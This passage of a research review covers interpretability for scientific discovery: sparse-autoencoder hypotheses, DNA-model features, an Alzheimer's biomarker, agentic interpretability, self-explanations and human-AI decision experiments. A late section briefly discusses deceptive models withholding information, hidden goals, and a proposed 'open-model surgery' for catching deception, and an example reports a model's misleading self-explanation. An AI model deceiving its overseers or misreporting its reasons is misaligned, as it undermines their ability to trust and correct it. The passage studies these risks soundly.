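Sparse autoencoders can do this without morphing anything. *Position* (2025), which argues for using them to discover unknown concepts, describes a method by Movva and colleagues for collections of text in which every item has an outcome, such as headlines and the number of readers who clicked on them.

The researchers first use a language model to convert each text to a list of numbers, and train a sparse autoencoder on the lists. They then select the autoencoder features that best predict the outcome, for instance with LASSO, a form of regression that sets most weights to zero. Finally, a language model compares texts that strongly activate a feature with texts that don't activate it, and describes the difference. The result is a hypothesis such as "headlines that ask a question get more clicks".

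Researchers no longer need the autoencoder at this point. People or a language model can label new headlines by whether they ask a question, and researchers can test the hypothesis on those labels alone. *Position* notes that there are many other natural ways to act on a concept once it is known. It also describes a study that applied autoencoders to the human ratings companies use to train chatbots. Among other surprises, the study found that raters often preferred toxic answers, which an analyst who tested only the preferences she expected might never have checked for.

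The description may not match the feature. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains one common check, which is to give a language model only the description and ask it to predict where the feature will be active in a new text. If the predictions correlate well with the real activations, the description is faithful to the feature. Having separate participants rate the mug shots serves the same purpose. The paper used such descriptions to find cues of AI-written text that worked well for detecting it.

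A faithful description can still belong to a misleading feature. Suppose that a newspaper publishes 100 sports stories, which 10% of readers click on, and 100 politics stories, which 4% click on. Nicknames appear in 80 of the sports headlines and 20 of the politics headlines, and have no effect on clicks. The average click rates are then

with a nickname: (80 × 10% + 20 × 4%) / 100 = 8.8%

without a nickname: (20 × 10% + 80 × 4%) / 100 = 5.2%

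The method would probably propose that nicknames attract readers. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) addresses this by letting researchers list other variables, such as newspaper section, that the selection step must account for. The nickname makes no difference within each section, so the selection step would no longer pick that feature. This works only if the researcher thinks to list the right variable.

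LASSO also has a weakness when predictors are highly correlated. Ludwig and Mullainathan point out that a slight change in the data can then shift the weight from one predictor to another, even though the predictions stay about equally accurate. A researcher could run LASSO on two halves of a dataset and get two different hypotheses, both proxies for the same underlying cause.

### Models of DNA and cells

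Some large models in biology are trained on data that people can't read unaided, so there is more reason to expect unknown concepts in them. The Arc Institute and Goodfire, an interpretability company, released a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features for Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from many kinds of organism. One feature was associated with prophages, stretches of DNA that viruses have inserted into bacterial genomes.

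An outside team, Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026), has since tested this finding in *LAMBDA* by running the feature over 80 bacterial genomes that contained 386 verified prophages. The feature scored 0.636 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier the team trained on Evo 2's activations with labelled examples scored 0.680, and geNomad, the best existing tool in the comparison, scored about 0.79. The feature picked out prophages cleanly in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places.

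That is a respectable result for a feature that nobody trained to find prophages, but biologists already knew about prophages and had a better way to find them. Such a rediscovery is useful mainly because it makes the features that match nothing known more interesting.

Lindsey and colleagues also found possible new prophages from DNA models' predictions, without reading the models' internals. Two or more models flagged 305 regions missing from the reference list. After reviewing the genes in each region by hand, the team classed 22 as likely and 92 as possible viral DNA. The other 191 were weaker candidates or probably something else.

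A dictionary as large as Evo 2's also makes it easy to find patterns that aren't there. If none of its 32,768 features were related to a disease, about 1,640 would still pass a test at the usual 5% level. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) searched the same dictionary for features linked to genomes of biosecurity interest. It used one dataset both to select the features and to display them, so it describes its results only as candidate associations. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) recommends pairing a search for many hypotheses with methods designed to test many at once.

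Results from models of single cells are less encouraging. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) examined more than 107,000 features in two such models, Geneformer and scGPT. Depending on the layer and model, 29% to 59% of features matched entries in databases of known biology. But the paper found little sign that the models represent which genes control which others. They seem mostly to have learned which genes tend to be active together, so a feature is probably not good evidence that one gene switches on another. The unmatched features could be new biology or noise, and a biologist can't use the databases to determine which.

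### Alzheimer's disease and the length of DNA fragments

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* makes the most prominent claim of a new discovery. It describes joint work with Prima Mente, which had built Pleiades, a model of human DNA and of methylation, the chemical marks that help control which genes are active. With a classifier added on top, Pleiades could detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in blood. The researchers trained this classifier on data from 81 people, about half of whom had the disease.

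Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation, so the researchers expected the model to rely on it. Probes showed that the model's activations contained information about both methylation and fragment length. To find out which the classifier used, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder and used attribution to trace the diagnoses back to its features. Nine features accounted for most of the performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.

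To turn this into a testable hypothesis, the researchers left Pleiades aside. They calculated seven statistics about fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, 2,478 in all, and kept the 11 that proved consistently useful in the training data. They fed these into a simple logistic regression and tested it on 25 people from a different study. They did the same with the kinds of variable that earlier papers had used:

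| Variables in the simple model | AUC on 25 new people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell types the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Fragment length was the only one of the three that did better than chance on its own. But the intervals are so wide that the comparison with methylation is uncertain. With 25 people, a few different diagnoses could change the ranking.

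Goodfire's *Life Sciences* page calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data. That seems premature, because the companies that proposed the hypothesis also ran the test, and they describe the work as an early proof of concept, with validation in larger groups still under way.

It is also debatable how much the internals were needed. Cancer researchers already use fragment length to detect disease, so an expert might have thought to try it. Anyone who had put all three kinds of variable through the same simple procedure would have got the same table without examining Pleiades's internals. Goodfire makes the more modest claim that interpretability helps researchers choose which of many possible signals to test first. That could save a lot of time when each test is expensive. To measure the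 saving, researchers could ask experts to rank candidate signals before seeing what the model relies on, then check how far down the list the successful ones were.

### When the model relies on an artefact

The Alzheimer's result could be an artefact, an accidental association in the data like the one between smiling and femininity in Carter and Nielsen's face models. Fragment length may reflect the disease, or differences in how clinics collected blood from patients and healthy volunteers. Goodfire acknowledges that its methods can't distinguish between these explanations.

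As a precaution, the researchers ranked the measurements within each person. The ranks would stay the same if careless handling shortened the fragments in every region of a sample equally, but not if it affected some regions more than others. The second group of patients is a stronger safeguard. Its members differed in age and in how doctors had diagnosed them, so an artefact of the first study would often fail to carry over, though one common to both studies would remain. The simple model failed to detect Parkinson's disease (AUC 0.51), which is some evidence against a general effect of being ill, though not against every difference in handling.

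Artefacts are a problem for any statistical finding, but a readable hypothesis gives people a chance to spot them. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared the answers of different chatbots and produced hypotheses about offers of further help, requests for clarification and, in one case, corrupted characters. A reader can see at once that the last is probably about file formats. The same feature could have gone unnoticed if it had remained one of thousands of unnamed inputs to an accurate classifier. Ludwig and Mullainathan add that disproving a spurious correlation is itself useful.

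The analysis can also be wrong about the model, identifying a feature the model never relied on. Orgad and colleagues argue that putting a finding to practical use is evidence against this. The simple Alzheimer's classifier provides some evidence of this kind, since fragment length would have been less likely to work on new patients if the attribution had picked it by mistake. Researchers can also test their tools on cases where they already know the answer. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which calls such methods for image models underdeveloped and untested, evaluates its own method in controlled settings before relying on it for discovery. For the doctor, this would mean checking that a tool can find signs of disease radiologists already know before trusting its results about the texture.

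### Illusions of understanding

Even a true hypothesis can leave scientists overconfident. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett argue that AI tools can make scientists believe they understand more than they do. They describe three illusions. In an illusion of explanatory depth, scientists mistake a tool's success for their own understanding. In an illusion of exploratory breadth, they think they are considering every hypothesis when they are considering only those the tool can test. In an illusion of objectivity, they forget that the tool reflects the choices of the people who built it and supplied its data.

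Reading a model's internals is partly a response to the first worry, because it aims to replace an opaque prediction with something people can examine. It could also make the illusion more convincing. Because "well-groomed" is a familiar phrase, readers may feel that it explains the judges' decisions. But the two named features account for only part of the mug-shot model's predictions, and nobody has established how either influences a real judge. The knot theorem is less vulnerable to this illusion because its proof doesn't depend on anyone feeling that they understand it.

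The second worry applies to every case here. Ludwig and Mullainathan count it as an advantage that their hypotheses are always measurable in the data, but Messeri and Crockett would see a risk that scientists neglect what the data leave out. The model of judges' decisions had mug shots but no record of what anyone said at the hearing, so researchers could never have learned from it that a defence lawyer's argument mattered. If many laboratories read the same few models, they may also converge on the same hypotheses, much as Go players converged on the same moves.

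Scientists have always had blind spots, and a model can direct them to variables they would have ignored, such as fragment length. Whether the model widens their search overall depends on whether they use it alongside other methods or instead of them. Ludwig and Mullainathan say that many true hypotheses do not show up in raw correlations, and that finding them takes background knowledge such as theory.

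Messeri and Crockett draw on research in psychology and the social sciences, but their paper doesn't measure how often users of these tools overrate their understanding. An experiment could measure this by giving one group of scientists a model's predictions and another group the same predictions with a named feature. Both groups would then rate their understanding and predict what would happen in new circumstances, such as a different county or a different way of storing blood. If the named feature raised the ratings more than the accuracy of the scientists' own predictions, it would have produced the kind of illusion Messeri and Crockett describe.

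## Models that teach people about themselves

The researchers who studied Pleiades had to work out that it relied on the length of DNA fragments, because the model could only give a diagnosis. A language model can answer questions, so a person could ask it what it has learned. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes building interpretability around such conversations.

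Agentic interpretability is defined as a conversation in which the AI helps proactively, for instance by clearing up a confusion that the person hasn't noticed. The conversation runs over many turns, so each explanation can build on the last. The AI forms a mental model of what the person knows and misunderstands, and the person gradually forms one of how the AI works. The AI's mental model can be as simple as remembering that the person has never heard of gravitational waves. Without it, the AI would have to guess what she needs or explain everything at length.

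Kim and colleagues contrast this with inspective interpretability, in which researchers examine a model without its cooperation, using methods such as probes, sparse autoencoders and attribution. These methods produce something that other people can check, such as a list of features, whereas every conversation is different. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model could write a summary at the end of a conversation, like the minutes of a meeting. They also accept that conversation is an inefficient way to get a complete explanation of a model.

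### An imagined chess tutor

The proposal borrows an idea from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that people learn best from tasks they can't yet do alone but can do with guidance. He called this range of tasks the zone of proximal development. Neither a beginner who has just learned how chess pieces move nor a player who already understands AlphaZero's queen sacrifices would learn anything from studying them.

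Kim and colleagues imagine a version of AlphaZero, built on a language model, that tutors a chess player. It talks with her and finds that she understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It then introduces a concept that has no human name, which they call super_chess_37, and designs puzzles that are just hard enough for her. Her questions and mistakes help the tutor choose what to explain next. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts worked only from fixed sets of puzzles and solutions.

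An existing language model could act as such a tutor by reading a chess engine's analysis and discussing it with the player. But it would be explaining another system from outside, and might invent a plausible reason for a move that isn't why the engine chose it. Kim and colleagues envision a tutor in which the same network has both the superhuman concept and the ability to talk about it.

### Testing the learner

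To find out whether the player has learned the concept, Kim and colleagues would ask her to predict it in new cases. They write the concept as a function f that gives a value c for an input x and an output y:

c = f(x, y)

For super_chess_37, c might be "present" or "absent" in a given position. The player predicts c, and the researchers count how often her prediction, ĉ, is correct. The same test works for concepts outside chess, such as whether a language model would rate an answer as good. If nobody can compute f, researchers would have to measure results instead, such as whether the player's Elo rating rises.

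The choice of test cases affects how well a score measures learning. If the concept is present in 10 of 100 positions, a player who has learned nothing can score 90% by always answering "absent". That strategy scores only 50% if the concept is present in half of the positions.

A harder problem is that the learner's replies are part of the method. Two players using the same tutor will ask different questions and so get different explanations, which makes it hard to repeat an experiment or isolate what helped. Kim and colleagues call this "human-entangled-in-the-loop".

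A controlled trial of an AI tutor would be expensive but possible, because researchers can randomly assign people to the tutor and compare average scores even though each conversation is different. To test whether tailoring helps, they could have one group talk to the tutor and each member of a second group read a transcript of someone else's conversation. Both groups would see the same explanations, but only the first group's would be tailored to each person's gaps in knowledge. The first group might still do better partly because they took part in a conversation instead of reading one, so a third group could talk to a tutor that didn't adapt to what they knew.

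Kim and colleagues report no such trial, and all their examples of agentic interpretability are hypothetical. The experiments on new words and self-explanations described below tested language models, not human learners. None of this work shows that people learn more when a model teaches them about itself.

Kim and colleagues suggest using language models as stand-ins for learners during development, because experiments with people are slow and costly. Work on new words for machine concepts gives a reason for caution.

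### Why machine concepts might need new words

The chess tutor gives its concept a made-up name because familiar words mislead people about what a model represents, according to *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025). For example, OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". The label suggests that the network has the human concept of sentiment. A new word would remind people that the network's concept may differ from the human one in ways nobody has discovered yet.

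Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that useful words are neither too specific nor too general. A word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table would hardly ever apply, and a word like "thing" conveys almost no information. In their view, a complete map of a network's circuits is too specific, and tests of its outputs alone are too general.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that new words are useful even if people can describe any concept with existing ones, because long descriptions get in the way of communication and can't be combined as easily as "house" and "boat" can in "houseboat". This is a good argument for naming a concept that people already grasp, but it doesn't show that naming a concept helps people grasp it. The three acknowledge that being able to refer to a concept is different from understanding it.

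### Training a new word into a model

A language model converts each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers, its embedding, before the first layer. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim add an entry to this vocabulary and use it in prompts such as "Give me a response you think is ___". They pair each prompt x with a response that shows the concept (y⁺) and one that doesn't (y⁻). Training then looks for the embedding e that solves

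minimise over e: average of L(x, y⁺, y⁻)

The loss L decreases as the model becomes more likely to produce y⁺ relative to y⁻. Everything else in the model stays frozen, so it behaves exactly as before when the prompt doesn't contain the new word. Like activation steering, this method changes behaviour by supplying a vector, but the vector enters through the prompt and users can combine it with ordinary language.

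Most of the experiments taught human concepts to Gemma, a small open model from Google. Gemma never complied on the test questions when asked for answers of 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words, but it often did when a newly trained word replaced "ensure" in the request. Another new word stood for variety. Without it, Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7 when guessing a hidden number from 1 to 9, and had only about a 20% chance of finding the number in 100 guesses, while random guessing has a 69% chance within ten guesses (1 − (8/9)¹⁰). The word made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

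One experiment went in the other direction, from machine to human. Gemma scored several of its own responses to each question, and the researchers trained a word on the contrast between the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Asked for an extremely "good" response in this new sense, Gemma wrote effusively. Asked for an extremely "not good" one, it refused to give a recipe for tiramisu. On Gemma's own five-point scale, the "good" responses averaged 3.8 and the "not good" ones 3.2.

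A person could learn from this that Gemma gives higher scores to rich language and lower scores to refusals. But she could also have learned this by reading the high-scoring and low-scoring responses that the researchers used for training. The experiment didn't compare the two ways of learning it.

### Asking the model what the word means

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can define a word it has seen only in use. They trained words for seven simple concepts, including flattery, short answers and wrong answers, in a newer version of Gemma, then asked it what each word meant. Gemma described the word for wrong answers as "a digital shrug".

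To check such definitions, they put the definition in the prompt in place of the word and measured how much of the intended change it produced:

(result with the definition − ordinary result) / (training examples − ordinary result)

One new word stood for single-sentence answers. Gemma's answers normally averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training examples averaged 1.2. Asked for synonyms of the new word, Gemma offered "lack", among others. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average fell to 15.8 sentences, so this odd synonym produced

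(15.8 − 42.9) / (1.2 − 42.9) = 65%

of the intended change. It also shortened the answers of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such a word a machine-only synonym. People would not expect "lack" to mean "brief", but two different models responded as if it did.

Using language models as stand-in learners calls for caution. If a tutor model and a simulated student share associations that people don't have, the student may learn from an explanation that would confuse a person.

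Across the seven concepts, the trained words produced 92% of the intended change on average. Longer definitions produced 83%, but the first synonym Gemma gave produced only 25%. Some synonyms seem to reflect the starting point of training more than its result. The word for "uses 'like' a lot" started training from the embedding of "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". These synonyms changed Gemma's behaviour by 5% or less.

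The longer definitions are also less impressive than they look, because Gemini wrote them after reading Gemma's answers to twelve questions. If Gemma flatters the reader whenever the new word appears, Gemini can infer that the word means flattery even if Gemma never describes it. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that something like this happened with the "like" word. In these experiments, the model could read the new words but was not allowed to write them. A chess tutor built this way could therefore not yet use super_chess_37 in its own sentences.

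### Whether a model's explanations predict its behaviour

A model can teach people about itself only if what it says is true. Kim and colleagues concede that models often can't accurately explain their own behaviour, much as native speakers can't state the rules of their grammar.

Nobody can observe a model's "real reasons" directly, so researchers test explanations by what they help an observer to predict. In Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, a model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. An observer then predicts what the model will say about a similar patient, first without and then with the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

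(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an observer's accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the score is 0.1 / 0.3, or 33%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. Explanations raised accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. A model's own explanation helped more than one by a different model that had given the same answer, even when that model was stronger.

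But between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, and explained that it would avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, though a person who believed the explanation would have confidently predicted that it wouldn't.

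The observers here were language models, and the cases were mostly short lists of facts with a yes-or-no answer. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied surprising behaviour in more natural conversations. In 26 of 30 attempts to explain a short piece of code, for example, Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range for a function whose inputs were named "max" and "min". When the inputs were renamed "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30 attempts, so the names apparently caused the mistake.

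Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change a target model's behaviour. Opus could also consult three tools that read the target model's activations: a sparse autoencoder, a tool that described activations in words, and one that answered questions about them. None of the tools improved its predictions. Their outputs usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but almost never connected them. The descriptions of activations explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

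Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to explain their own behaviour, using explanations that an AI investigator had written after testing such edits. The trained models' explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong. If people are like the strong observers, an expert might be better off without such explanations.

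In cases like the coding mistake, the person can learn more simply by renaming the inputs and seeing what happens. They only need the model's explanation to get the idea for the experiment. This doesn't work when no simple edit isolates the cause, for example when researchers want to know whether a model silently suspected that it was being tested.

### Training models to describe their own activations

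Some researchers want to make models' self-explanations more reliable by training models to match what interpretability tools find. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) studied Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They took features from its sparse autoencoders and existing descriptions of them, such as "city names", and trained several models to produce each feature's description from its vector. They then tested these models on unseen features and on whole activations.

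| Model that writes the description | Match with reference descriptions of features | Accuracy on whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the model itself) | 76 | 50 |
| Llama 3 8B (its predecessor) | 77 | 49 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (a larger relative) | 74 | 34 |
| Qwen3 8B (an unrelated model) | 70 | 21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B without training | 40 | 43 |

Both scores are out of 100. An AI judge gave the first, and the second measures how well another model could predict from the description where the activation would be strong.

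Li and colleagues see the results as evidence of privileged access, meaning a model can learn to explain itself better than another model can. But the predecessor explained the model as well as the model itself did. The advantage therefore seems to come from having similar activations, as they suggest, rather than from being the same model.

Their other tests were closer to what a user might ask. They gave Qwen3 8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A" and asked how its answer would change without the hint. Its replies were fully correct 9% of the time before training and 83% after, compared with 58% for a Llama model trained on the same task.

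Belinda Li, the first author, sets out a wider programme in *Introspective Interpretability*. She calls a model introspective if it meets three conditions. Suppose the doctor's model could talk and tended to agree with whatever diagnosis the doctor suggested. It should report that the doctor's suggestion influenced its answer (self-consistency). If developers trained this tendency away, the report should change too (causality). And the model should explain itself better than a second model could with the same resources and access to the first model's inputs and outputs (privileged access).

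The evidence on the third condition is mixed. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour and each other's, and found that each model predicted the other as well as it predicted itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, cites a study by Song and colleagues in which models predicted their own sampling temperature, which controls how random their output is, no better than they predicted other models'. Models may have privileged access on some questions and not on others. This hardly matters for the doctor, who needs a true explanation and can get it from any model that provides one.

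It is harder to guarantee that a model's descriptions of itself are true. Li and colleagues trained their models on the output of other interpretability methods, so a model may learn to repeat those methods' errors. Training also changes the model, so a description of the old version may not fit the new one. They avoided this mismatch by explaining only the original, frozen model. They also warn that fluent self-descriptions could lead people to trust a model too much, and recommend that anyone using these descriptions for important decisions check them with more rigorous methods.

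### What a model can put into words

Even an honest model could teach people only what it can express. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found that a language model can report only a small part of what it represents.

Their method, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction in activation space for each word in the model's vocabulary. Moving an activation along that direction makes the model more likely to say the word, either immediately or later. To find these directions at a given layer, they calculate

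J = average of ∂(final activation) / ∂(activation at this layer)

over 1,000 texts. J estimates how a change at this layer would carry through to the last one, where the model turns activations into scores for words. Averaging over many texts picks out what the model is generally ready to say, and not just what it happens to say in one context.

In one experiment they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "soccer" just before the model answered "Soccer". They then swapped the strengths of the soccer and rugby directions. If these were the first two entries of a three-number activation, the swap would be

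(3, 1, 2) → (1, 3, 2)

The model now answered "Rugby". Across many categories, swaps like this put the new item among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time.

This is true partly because the researchers chose the directions for their effect on words. In a more informative test, they split fuller concept vectors into a part made of these directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance, but swapping it worked 59% of the time, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder at the same strength. Most of what the model represents about a concept therefore seems to have little direct influence on what it reports.

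A model can also use information without being ready to name it. When Sonnet had to continue a story set in the past, it kept to the past tense, but the word "past" never appeared in the lens. When it had to answer a question about when the events took place, "past" did appear as it read the same story. This suggests that the right question can make information available for a model to name, which is encouraging for teaching by conversation. But "past" is an ordinary word for a familiar idea. The lens covers only single entries in the model's vocabulary, so it can't show whether a question would also help with a concept like the nameless texture in the doctor's scans.

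### When the model does not cooperate

Kim and colleagues accept that their approach suits cooperative models. A deceptive model could withhold information, so they recommend inspective methods for high-stakes work such as auditing a model for hidden goals. They see a chance to learn from models now, while most still cooperate.

One proposed way to question a model that might be deceptive is "open-model surgery", in which researchers would talk to the model while altering its internals, as neurosurgeons talk to patients who are awake during brain surgery. They might suppress a circuit, ask the model to explain how its behaviour had changed, and compare its explanation with what they had done. A deceptive model would have to keep its story consistent with evidence that it did not control.

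Kim and colleagues don't test this idea. In the soccer experiment, altering the model's activations changed its report as well as its choice, so a researcher who suppressed a circuit might also disturb the representations the model uses to describe itself. The researcher could then mistake a damaged explanation for a dishonest one.

Critics also argue that a model that keeps track of what a person knows and misunderstands is better equipped both to teach her and to deceive her. Training models to track this before anyone can reliably detect deception might therefore make them more dangerous.

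Another objection is that better understanding may not prevent gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence to AI systems. People may know they are handing over too many decisions and do it anyway because their competitors are doing the same. Good explanations could weaken the incentive to leave people out by making it easier to keep them involved, but that depends on how much time the explanations take. A manager who needs an hour of tutoring to follow each decision will still be slower than a rival who lets the AI decide.

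## Explanations shown while a person decides

A doctor with a patient waiting doesn't have an hour to learn from her model, so any explanation she gets will probably appear beside the model's answer, as a highlighted patch of the scan or a few sentences of reasoning. Ideally, it would lead her to accept correct answers and reject wrong ones. Researchers have tested this many times, with mostly disappointing results.

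### When to accept the model's answer

Suppose the doctor and the model read the same 100 scans. She is right on 70, the model is right on 80, and both are wrong on 10. At least one of them is right on the other 90, so both are right on 60.

| Who is right | Scans | Correct if she always accepts the model | Correct if she always picks the better answer | Correct in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
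| Both | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Only the model | 20 | 20 | 20 | 14 |
| Only the doctor | 10 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Neither | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 90 | 78 |

In the last column, she keeps her own answer on 4 of the 10 scans where only she is right, and wrongly overrides the model on 6 of the 20 where only it is right. Her score is

80 + 4 (right answers kept) − 6 (right advice rejected) = 78

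The model scores 80 alone, so complementarity would require the two of them together to score above 80. She misread six scans because she accepted the model's advice when it was wrong (over-reliance) and another six because she rejected good advice (under-reliance).

Now suppose the hospital adds explanations that only make the model more convincing. She keeps only 2 of her own right answers and rejects only 2 of the model's right answers. Her score rises to 80 + 2 − 2 = 80, although she now catches half as many of the model's mistakes. This would look like a success in a trial that reports only the average score. Researchers have to look separately at the cases where the model is wrong to see the problem.

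### Highlighted pixels

The early experiments used models much weaker than today's, but they were designed to separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the advice itself. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), Chu, Roy and Andreas recruited 1,058 people online to guess the ages of people in photographs. Some guessed unaided, some first saw a neural network's guess, and some first saw both the network's guess and a saliency map. A saliency map is a copy of the photograph that highlights the pixels that most influenced the network's guess. The researchers calculated these maps by attribution, the approach that Davies and colleagues later applied to knots.

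To test whether the explanation's quality mattered, the researchers paired the same guesses with three kinds of map. The real maps highlighted eyes, wrinkles and mouths. The misleading maps came from another network, trained on photographs in which the brightness of the background indicated the person's age. These maps often highlighted the wall behind the face. The random maps highlighted blobs near the edge of the picture.

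| What participants saw | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 |
| Network's guess | 8.4 |
| Guess and real map | 8.0 |
| Guess and misleading map | 8.5 |
| Guess and random map | 8.7 |

The network alone was off by 8.5 years. People clearly did better when they saw its guess, but none of the maps made a significant further difference to their accuracy or to how closely they followed the network. Participants rated the real maps 5.4 out of 7 for being clear and reasonable, and gave even the random ones 4.7. One participant noticed that the misleading maps were "totally out of whack, like on the wall". Another thought the network had done a poor job of finding the face but went along with it because the ages sounded about right.

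The experiment was large enough to have a 93% chance of detecting a one-year difference, so the smaller gap of 0.7 years between real and random maps could still be genuine. But presenting the network as a teammate called Pat, with a picture, also reduced the error to 8.0 years, even though it gave participants no information about how the network worked.

### A model with nothing hidden

A saliency map shows which parts of an input a network relied on, but not how it used them. A complete explanation might be more useful. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) could offer one because its model was a linear regression, which predicts an apartment's price by multiplying each feature by a fixed weight and adding up the results. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices, most of them with the model's help.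 Some saw all of its weights, while others saw only its predictions. The researchers also varied whether the model used two features or eight, and chose apartments for which both versions almost always gave the same prediction.

People who saw the two-feature model's weights were the best at guessing its predictions. On ordinary apartments, they followed those predictions no more closely than people shown a black-box eight-feature model followed theirs, though following the two-feature model exactly would have improved their estimates.

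The researchers then showed everyone a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, however few bedrooms there were, so the bathrooms alone contributed

3 × $350,000 = $1,050,000

to a price that was clearly too high. Someone who can see this weight should find the mistake easier to spot. In fact, people who saw the weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who didn't. The same thing happened when the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices.

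Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the apartment itself. In a later experiment, they added a note that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. People who saw the weights also corrected mistakes better in an experiment where everyone estimated all the prices before seeing the model, perhaps because they had already noticed the unusual number of bathrooms.

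People can predict what a model will say without knowing when it is wrong. Mayne and colleagues found that language models' explanations of themselves helped an observer predict the models' answers, but this kind of result doesn't by itself show that explanations help people notice errors. The observer in such a test also has to pay attention to the explanation, which a busy doctor may not do.

### Persuasion in both directions

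Some experiments before 2020 found that explanations improved people's decisions. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that the AI in these experiments was more accurate than the people it advised. In one test on detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%. When the AI is more accurate than people, an explanation can raise their scores just by getting them to agree with the AI more often, and letting the AI decide alone would be more accurate still.

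Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which their AI was about as accurate as people were. Participants either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. About 100 people took part in each condition. For the reviews, the researchers paid a bonus for scores above 90%, which nobody could earn by copying the AI because it was right only 84% of the time.

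For beer reviews, unaided people were right 82% of the time. They were right 89% of the time when they saw the model's recommendation and its confidence (its estimate of how likely it was to be right), and 88% when the researchers also highlighted the words that counted most towards the recommendation. The pattern was similar in the other two tasks. People and AI together did better than either did alone, which is complementarity, but adding explanations to the confidence figure did not significantly improve accuracy.

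Explanations tended to make people more accurate when the recommendation was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects largely cancelled out in the averages. On book reviews, however, people did better with explanations even when the model was wrong. Most of the model's mistakes on those reviews were easy to spot, so participants may have learned to be more suspicious of it.

Improving the explanations did not solve the problem. Participants did no better when one of the researchers chose the highlighted phrases by hand than when the computer chose them. For the logic questions, the researchers used short written arguments as explanations, including convincing ones for wrong answers. Chatbots can now write such arguments for almost any answer, so this part of the experiment may be the most relevant to current systems.

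The team also tried showing evidence for the two most likely answers whenever the AI was unsure. This made people agree with the AI less often in those cases, but did not make their final answers significantly more accurate. Someone who rightly doubts the AI still has to work out the correct answer.

### Combining the experiments

A single experiment may be unrepresentative, so researchers also pool results from many. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did the same for generative AI, which includes language models, using results from 420 papers.

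Both analyses express differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the usual spread of scores. If the spread is 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a gap of 5 points.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
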